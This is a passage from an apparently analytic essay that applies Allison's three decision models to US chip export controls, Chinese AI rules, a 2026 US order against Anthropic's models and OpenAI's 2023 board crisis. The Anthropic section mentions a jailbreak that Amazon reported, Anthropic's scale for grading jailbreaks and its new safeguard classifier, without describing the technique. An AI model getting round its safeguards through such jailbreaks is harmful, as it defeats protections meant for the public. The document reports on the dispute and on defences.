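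Most of this debate stays within Model I, including the disagreement over how well labs should protect themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* advised states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argued that if frontier projects did become very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommended nearly the opposite of avoiding hardening, which was to make the whole AI ecosystem resilient so that attackers would gain less.

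A few strategists have examined the people and organizations within states. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argued that stability depends on what decision makers believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a "cartel" in which both states and companies would enforce standards separating military from civilian AI.

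### Allison on AI

Allison's own writing on AI is mostly about nations. In 2023, he and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote *The National Insecurity of AI* the next year, after a workshop of the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum for US foreign policy specialists. He argued that nobody knows how likely the worst risks of AI are or what to do about them, and advised readers to consult the history of nuclear weapons.

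Allison's main lesson from Cold War nuclear history is a Model I argument. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have liked most to be the only nuclear power, but each preferred being one of two to being one of several, so they had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other's leaders to keep tight control of their weapons. Allison thought the United States and China might find similar common interests in AI.

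He then listed the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which he considered more important than the similarities. Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, but private companies "make the key choices" about which AI models to train, which risks to accept and what to disclose. He called proposals to nationalize the leading labs "sheer fantasy", partly because politicians depend on money from wealthy individuals and companies. That reasoning is closer to Model III. He predicted that, without a catastrophe, Washington would have no more success limiting AI than it had with social media. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models is at least a partial exception.

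If companies make the key choices, a theory about rival nations leaves much unexplained. Allison didn't apply his three models to those choices, and very few works on AI appear to use the models explicitly. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) cites *Essence of Decision*, but its subject is how to test AI systems for foreign policy work. *The Prompt War* (2025), on how AI decides about military intervention, cites a different Allison book, *Destined for War*, about rivalry between China and the United States.

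Ideas related to Allison's models are much more common than explicit uses of them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) explain the US–China technology conflict through internal features of each country, and journalists and policy researchers have reconstructed disputes between departments in detail without using Allison's terms. This work makes it possible to apply the models to the chip controls.

### The chip controls of October 2022

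On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters now needed a license, which officials would normally refuse. Two accounts draw on interviews with officials. Chivvis (2026) wrote a history of President Biden's China strategy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025.

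Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the strategic reason three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". According to Chivvis, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) believed that AI capability grew exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. They also feared that China could match advanced chips by combining many older ones. Given those beliefs, strict and early controls were a rational choice, so Model I explains well why the government acted and why it chose chips.

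It explains less about the form of the controls, which owed a lot to tools the Commerce Department already had. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars firms from buying American technology without a license. Suppliers got around this by shipping from outside the United States. The following year officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that covers goods made anywhere with American technology. Chris McGuire, who later worked on the 2022 controls at the NSC, told The Wire China that this had shown the government it had the means to cut China off. A former Commerce official said Biden's staff "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

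At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the government shouldn't also use its planned China rule against Russia. The government did so after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, months before the China controls came out. This wider use of the new repertoire fits the 1999 edition's point that organizations create capabilities as well as constrain leaders.

Later rules mostly fixed problems in earlier ones. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the changes up to 2024, and the table adds the latest rule.

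| Rule | Main restriction | Gap that followed or remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips above set limits for processing power and connection speed | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections, for China |
| October 2023 | Processing limit cut from 4,800 to 1,600; connection speed dropped as a test | Advanced memory and equipment made abroad |
| December 2024 | Advanced memory, foreign-made equipment and 140 more companies | Chinese firms could rent chips in other countries |
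| November 2026 | Chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese firms | Rule not yet in force |

This sequence doesn't favor Model II over Model I. An organization working out each step from the last could have produced it, but so could sensible officials responding to each new gap they learned of. The gradual approach was also partly deliberate, since Chivvis reports that Biden's officials decided to update the controls every year as chips improved. The 2022 decision itself broke sharply with the older policy, and a forecast based on existing routine would have missed it.

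Model III draws attention to the argument inside the administration. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted tough controls. The Treasury, the US Trade Representative and Commerce were more cautious. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought Washington would have more leverage if China depended on American chips. Much of this dispute was about facts, and Bendor and Hammond accused Allison of confusing such disputes with conflicts over goals. Asked about China's will to build its own chip industry in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a leading designer of the controls at the NSC, replied that "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei. If so, new controls would add little to China's motive. The two sides' goals also differed to some extent, because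 the Treasury placed more value on economic ties for their own sake.

Institutional role predicts the positions of the Treasury and Commerce quite well, but those of the NSC staff less well. Chhabra and several colleagues had argued for chip controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, before they joined the government. Their new posts gave them power but can't explain opinions they already held. The record of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, also fits only partly. In 2023 her department reportedly proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. Yet she supported other tightening measures and pressed allies hard to match them.

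Biden sided with the NSC, as Krasner would have expected of a president who cared about the issue. Bargaining may still have affected the timing. Officials had a plan by late 2021, and Chivvis attributes the delay until October 2022 to disputes between departments and lobbying by chipmakers. The Wire China reports instead that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, while talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make essential equipment, were moving slowly. If so, internal bargaining explains less of the delay, as with the U-2 flight in 1962. According to both accounts, China's military exercises after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 made it easier to go ahead.

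Many interviewees spoke anonymously, and the designers of the controls had an interest in making the policy look farsighted. But the Treasury's side is also on record, so the disagreement is hard to doubt.

### Chip policy under Trump

The action channel changed after Trump returned to office in 2025. According to The Wire China, he fired the NSC's senior director for technology in April, and his administration later closed the directorate that had led the work on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff. Decisions moved to a few people, especially Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took his case directly to Trump.

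In May 2025 the administration restricted exports of chip-design software, and in July it lifted the restriction after Beijing agreed to resume some sales of rare earths. This is consistent with a government using export controls as leverage. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell China less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H20, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Because the companies made that payment, not Beijing, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's access to the president is a more plausible part of the explanation. Some officials told The Wire China that the chip deals reflected a vacuum inside the government rather than a deliberate change of strategy.

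The same change is hard to explain with Model II. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* points out that the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations all used export controls and entity listings, but for very different purposes. Existing tools limited what each administration could do quickly but did not determine its goals.

Organizational capacity still mattered. In May 2025, as the administration dropped Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis warned that replacing it with country-by-country deals would produce thousands of licensing decisions that officials could not handle. By that autumn, tens of thousands of applications were waiting. The warning is more useful than a later explanation because it came before the backlog. However, staff losses and the priority given to trade talks also contributed to the delays.

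Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January by replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Newsday (2026) reported that the conditions included outside inspection, a ban on military use and a cap on sales to China at 50 percent of the number sold to US customers. Six weeks later, an official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

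A Model II analyst might blame the licensing process for the delay in H200 exports to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that Sacks said China was rejecting the chip, so either government could have caused the delay. Small shipments have since begun, according to *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China* on the investment site Webull.

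While it allowed these sales, the administration tightened other controls. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licenses for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that officials disagreed over whether a gap had ever existed. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule, effective in 90 days, requiring licenses for chips sent to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms.

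Huang had resigned four days earlier in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company. Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). A Model III analyst would notice that the controls' best-connected opponent had just left. But officials probably didn't draft the rule in four days, so his departure more likely affected when they announced it than what it contained. Commerce gave a Model I reason for the rule, saying that advances in cloud computing had made controlled chips easier to reach (Slashdot, *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

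### Chinese AI rules

A Model I account of Chinese AI policy begins with the leadership's goals. In 2017 the government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper describes heavy investment and little regulation over the next few years. From 2020 to 2022 the leaders cracked down on technology companies. They moved back toward encouraging development after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT revealed how far behind China was. Each change makes sense as a response to events, but outsiders infer the leaders' goals largely from the changes themselves, so the account is hard to disprove.

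Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, supplied better evidence for Model II in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. China's first three sets of AI rules dealt separately with recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. All three required developers to assess their own security and file information with the same government registry. Regulators could reuse the registry and gained experience with each rule.

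Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May 2026, describes the organizations involved. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, has written most of the binding AI rules. It long concentrated on political content, but it and the bodies under it have recently turned to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control. This shift is larger than simple inertia would predict, though the CAC still works through registration, testing and technical standards.

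After ChatGPT's release, top leaders apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy too. The NDRC plans the economy and has more interest in growth than the CAC. It began to co-sign important regulations in mid-2023, at about the time the rules on generative AI became milder. The draft rules required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought chatbots might never achieve, while the final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The NDRC may have argued for the change, companies may have lobbied for it, or the leaders may have changed their minds.

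Experts also influence Chinese AI policy. Committees under the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote early principles, and later documents still use some of their language. In 2024 scholars and engineers urged the government to create an AI safety institute so that China could join an international network of such institutes. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually formed an association of existing organizations, reportedly under the NDRC. That could be what Allison calls a resultant, an outcome of bargaining that no single participant chose, but outsiders don't know what each competitor wanted.

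Sheehan warns that turf wars in Beijing are very hard to understand from outside and calls parts of his account informed speculation. Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and he could not confirm how it works. By contrast, American officials have told reporters which department lost the argument over the 2023 chip limits. China may therefore look more like a unitary actor than the United States mainly because its officials talk less to reporters.

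Chivvis's account of the Chinese surveillance balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 shows that an action can look like a leader's decision when it isn't. Pentagon officials had tracked the balloon from its launch and concluded that wind had blown it off course. Its military operators still chose to continue the mission and collect intelligence, and Xi probably didn't know about it. If a Chinese cyberattack disabled an American data center, Washington would also need to know whether Xi had ordered it.

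## Lab and government choices in two disputes

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two best models worldwide. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from anonymous briefings and public statements. OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 is a useful comparison because the participants later had to testify in a lawsuit, which also brought out some of their text messages.

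### The order of June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company introduced the first one in April, giving access only to selected organizations through a program called Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards.

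*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs.

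On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US law treats such access as a "deemed export" even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

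Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

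The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* that White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told her that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier word of a national security threat. A source close to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

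Everyone here was defending their own conduct, most of them anonymously. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, also called the finding minor, so it is safe to say that Amodei disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It is much less certain that he also turned down any fix.

The launch is also in dispute. In Axios' *They screwed us*, administration officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, while the company says it had the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable. The order, dated 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's two public statements describe weeks of joint testing with the government before the launch but don't mention an approval.

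### The government's decision

A Model I explanation starts with the danger that an attacker who got past Fable's safeguards might gain some of Mythos's hacking ability. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because of what such attacks could do to banks. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one anonymous source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If officials believed this, it was reasonable to go without the models for a few weeks for the sake of safety.

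Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the order. They had raised a similar concern before. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic confirmed that the company had cut off a global telecoms firm at the government's request, but said the government had made no threat. Because both sides' accounts support the earlier concern, its existence is more credible than the claim that it helped cause the order.

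The official record contains little about motive. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, though he cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee on 14 July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

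Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company doesn't say when they reached that view. If they told Lutnick this before 12 June, that would be strong evidence against the Model I account, because he would have restricted a model that his own department's testers considered well protected. Anthropic also found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it had tested, so the government could check the result.

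The order also hurt another of the administration's goals. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* describes a program created in July 2025 to sell American AI systems to allies. Those allies had now seen Washington cut off two American models overnight. A rational government can accept such a setback, but Washington decided so quickly that it is doubtful anyone weighed it carefully.

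Model II better explains why officials worried about a jailbreak issued an order about nationality. The government had no established procedure for recalling an unsafe AI model, but it had export law. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for something. Kessler confirmed that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, and that no interagency review took place. The department could therefore send the letter within a day.

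Earlier on the day of the order, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, so they may have intended the worldwide shutdown rather than causing it by accident while trying to stop only foreigners. If so, the deemed-export rule, as the legal tool available to them, explains the form of the order more than its effect.

The main fact against Model II is that the government had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but not to a model itself, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. BIS had also added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008, so anyone forecasting from the bureau's recent behavior would have expected it to do nothing.

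Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the order's legal basis in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, so six days after the order, members of Congress who work on AI policy apparently did not know.

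Model III addresses that question. Using an is-informed letter kept three departments out of the formal decision, but other players had been active for weeks. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. If the report is right, the idea of controls predated Jassy's call, which gave supporters of controls their chance to act. That would also make Kessler's denial easier to reconcile with the press accounts.

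The Treasury's role in this dispute shows why a department's views shouldn't be inferred from its name. The Treasury had been among the more cautious departments on chip controls in 2022, but in this dispute Bessent pressed Anthropic hard and told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. Concern for the financial system could explain both positions.

The players had also quarreled before. Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. He and a White House official denied that the Pentagon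 fight had anything to do with the June order.

An anonymous official told Axios that some people in the administration had said it was time to give Anthropic a chance, and now felt that "They screwed us". In Allison's terms, these officials had lost some of their reputation by backing a position that failed. The quotation is good evidence that officials were angry, but not that their anger determined any government decision.

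If hostility to Anthropic was the real cause, officials should have gone easier on a lab they liked better, but they may not have. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This counts against the hostility explanation, though it's unclear how much choice OpenAI had. The public accounts also don't show who first proposed an export control that Friday, which official was behind the Commerce Department's 90-minute deadline, or whether anyone objected.

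### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's explanation sounds like Model I because, like most company statements, it presents the company as one actor with one set of reasons. Anthropic said that internal and outside testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It expected people to find narrower ones, since no lab knows how to prevent them all, and planned to detect and close them as they appeared. On this view, Amazon's finding was a small problem of a kind the company had already allowed for, and withdrawing Fable would have cut off a great many users for little gain in security. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop all new releases.

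The statements don't mention the company's commercial position. It had recently raised $65 billion and filed to sell shares to the public, and its rivals were competing hard. A Model I analyst would include these stakes too. Suppose that withdrawing the model voluntarily would have cost Anthropic $w$, and that it valued not conceding the principle at $v$. If a government order would cost $L$ and had probability $r$, then holding out made sense when

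$$rL < w + v$$

The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, so $L$ was probably larger than $w$. Holding out was therefore reasonable only if Anthropic thought an order unlikely or cared a lot about the principle. An explicit White House threat of export controls two weeks earlier would have made an order seem more likely, but the company's side disputes the threat. There is some evidence that Anthropic cared about the principle. It wrote that night that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

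An analyst using Model II looks at the company's safety routines. A safety framework, a lab's published rules for testing models and choosing safeguards, is much like a standard operating procedure. It sets in advance which tests staff must run and which results should delay a release, so that staff don't have to argue about this under the pressure of a launch. It also has the weakness Allison saw in such procedures, which is that the people who write it prepare only for the scenarios they have thought of.

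Anthropic didn't mention its formal framework in either statement on the dispute, so the framework's role in the decision is unknown. But the company did describe how it sorts jailbreaks. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, leaving a margin around the dangerous ones. A "minor" jailbreak gets into that margin, a "narrow harmful" one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable reported so far as minor. Once staff had classified Amazon's finding that way, their procedures probably called for a repair rather than a recall. The US Air Force's manuals similarly led its planners away from a small air strike in 1962.

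Government officials and other labs had no agreed scale of this kind. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to have a team watch for reports around the clock. These changes fit Allison's expectation that organizations change sharply after a dramatic failure.

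Routine may also explain the quarrel over the access list, though nobody at Anthropic has confirmed this. Glasswing had grown in stages, from 12 launch partners to about 40 more companies and then the 111 organizations. Staff may have seen adding another 50 as the next step, while officials saw a company going beyond what they had approved.

Anthropic's leaders changed the company's routines before the crisis, which is evidence against Model II's claim that routines tightly constrain what leaders can do. In the month before the launch, they doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams, and they set a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.

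The record contains almost no evidence bearing on Model III. Amodei argued with officials by phone, and senior technical staff took over the talks in Washington. Lutnick addressed his letter of 26 June to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, but that isn't enough to show that Anthropic had put forward a less irritating negotiator, even though Axios had reported personality clashes. The press and company accounts describe no argument among Anthropic's executives about withdrawing Fable. If the executives had all agreed at once, Model III would have little to explain, but the accounts don't show that they did. A company about to sell shares has good reason to keep its disagreements private.

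### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's public explanation for dismissing Altman gave just as little detail. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Much more became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The case went to a jury trial in the spring of 2026.

A nonprofit board of six controlled the company. Four directors approved the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, who was also chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who was not at the meeting. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give most of the sequence:

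- **Friday 17 November:** The board dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit the same day.
- **Sunday 19 November:** The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.
- **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.
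- **Tuesday 21 November:** OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and he and Brockman were back the next day. D'Angelo alone of the four kept his seat.

About 500 employees signed the protest letter at first. By the end of Monday, 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 out of 700, probably from an earlier count. Sutskever and Murati both signed.

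Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever acted as a player in Allison's bureaucratic politics model, counting votes and controlling who knew what. He also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to feel strongly either way.

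Witnesses have interests too. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers. Altman, a defendant, testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But opposing lawyers could question these witnesses, whereas nobody can question an unnamed White House official. Their most useful answers are the ones that embarrassed them, such as Sutskever's admissions that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that he hadn't thought to check with other people it named.

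The text messages are better evidence still, because the players wrote them privately during the bargaining. On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors with three Microsoft executives, according to GeekWire. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two candidates and later testified that he did so because of their ties to competitors. By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, without himself. Microsoft's president thought Summers too risky. Altman wrote of the arrangement, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Allison would have called the new board a resultant. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The thread contains only one side of the negotiation, so it can't show what the departing directors demanded in return.

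Model I, which treats an organization as a unitary actor, works badly for OpenAI as a whole. The company reversed Altman's dismissal within five days, though nothing new had emerged to show that he had been candid. Its leaders also disagreed about whether the company should survive. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This disagreement makes it hard to explain the reversal as the decision of a single actor that had learned how much damage the dismissal would do.

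Model II is useful mainly for identifying the routines the board lacked. The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but little practice in using it, and Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Nadella, who had no advance notice, called it "amateur city" in testimony covered by Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. However, the moves that settled the dispute, Microsoft's job offer and the staff's threat, followed no routine.

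Model III explains this case best. Hoyt's three conditions for using it (a group decides, no member can settle the matter alone, and the members disagree) fit this case much better than they fit Kennedy's ExComm. But the model has trouble explaining why 97 percent of employees signed the letter. If people's jobs shape their views, researchers, managers and salespeople should have disagreed, and Sutskever should not have changed sides in three days while holding the same two jobs. Some may have signed because they feared losing their jobs or shares, or because everyone around them was signing. The letter alone isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

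OpenAI's staff could win because a lab's value lies largely in people who can leave. The directors kept their full legal authority through the weekend, but by Monday night nearly all the company's employees were threatening to work for Microsoft. By contrast, Lutnick's order would still have bound Anthropic if half of the Commerce Department had resigned on 12 June. Investors also have a role in a company that they don't have in a government. Microsoft helped choose OpenAI's board members even though it had no seat on the board, and Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and the source of the complaint against it.

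Companies are also less obliged to explain themselves. Kessler had to answer questions in Congress about a month after the Anthropic order. OpenAI's directors and executives gave their fullest public accounts only when Musk's lawsuit compelled them to, about two years or more after the event.
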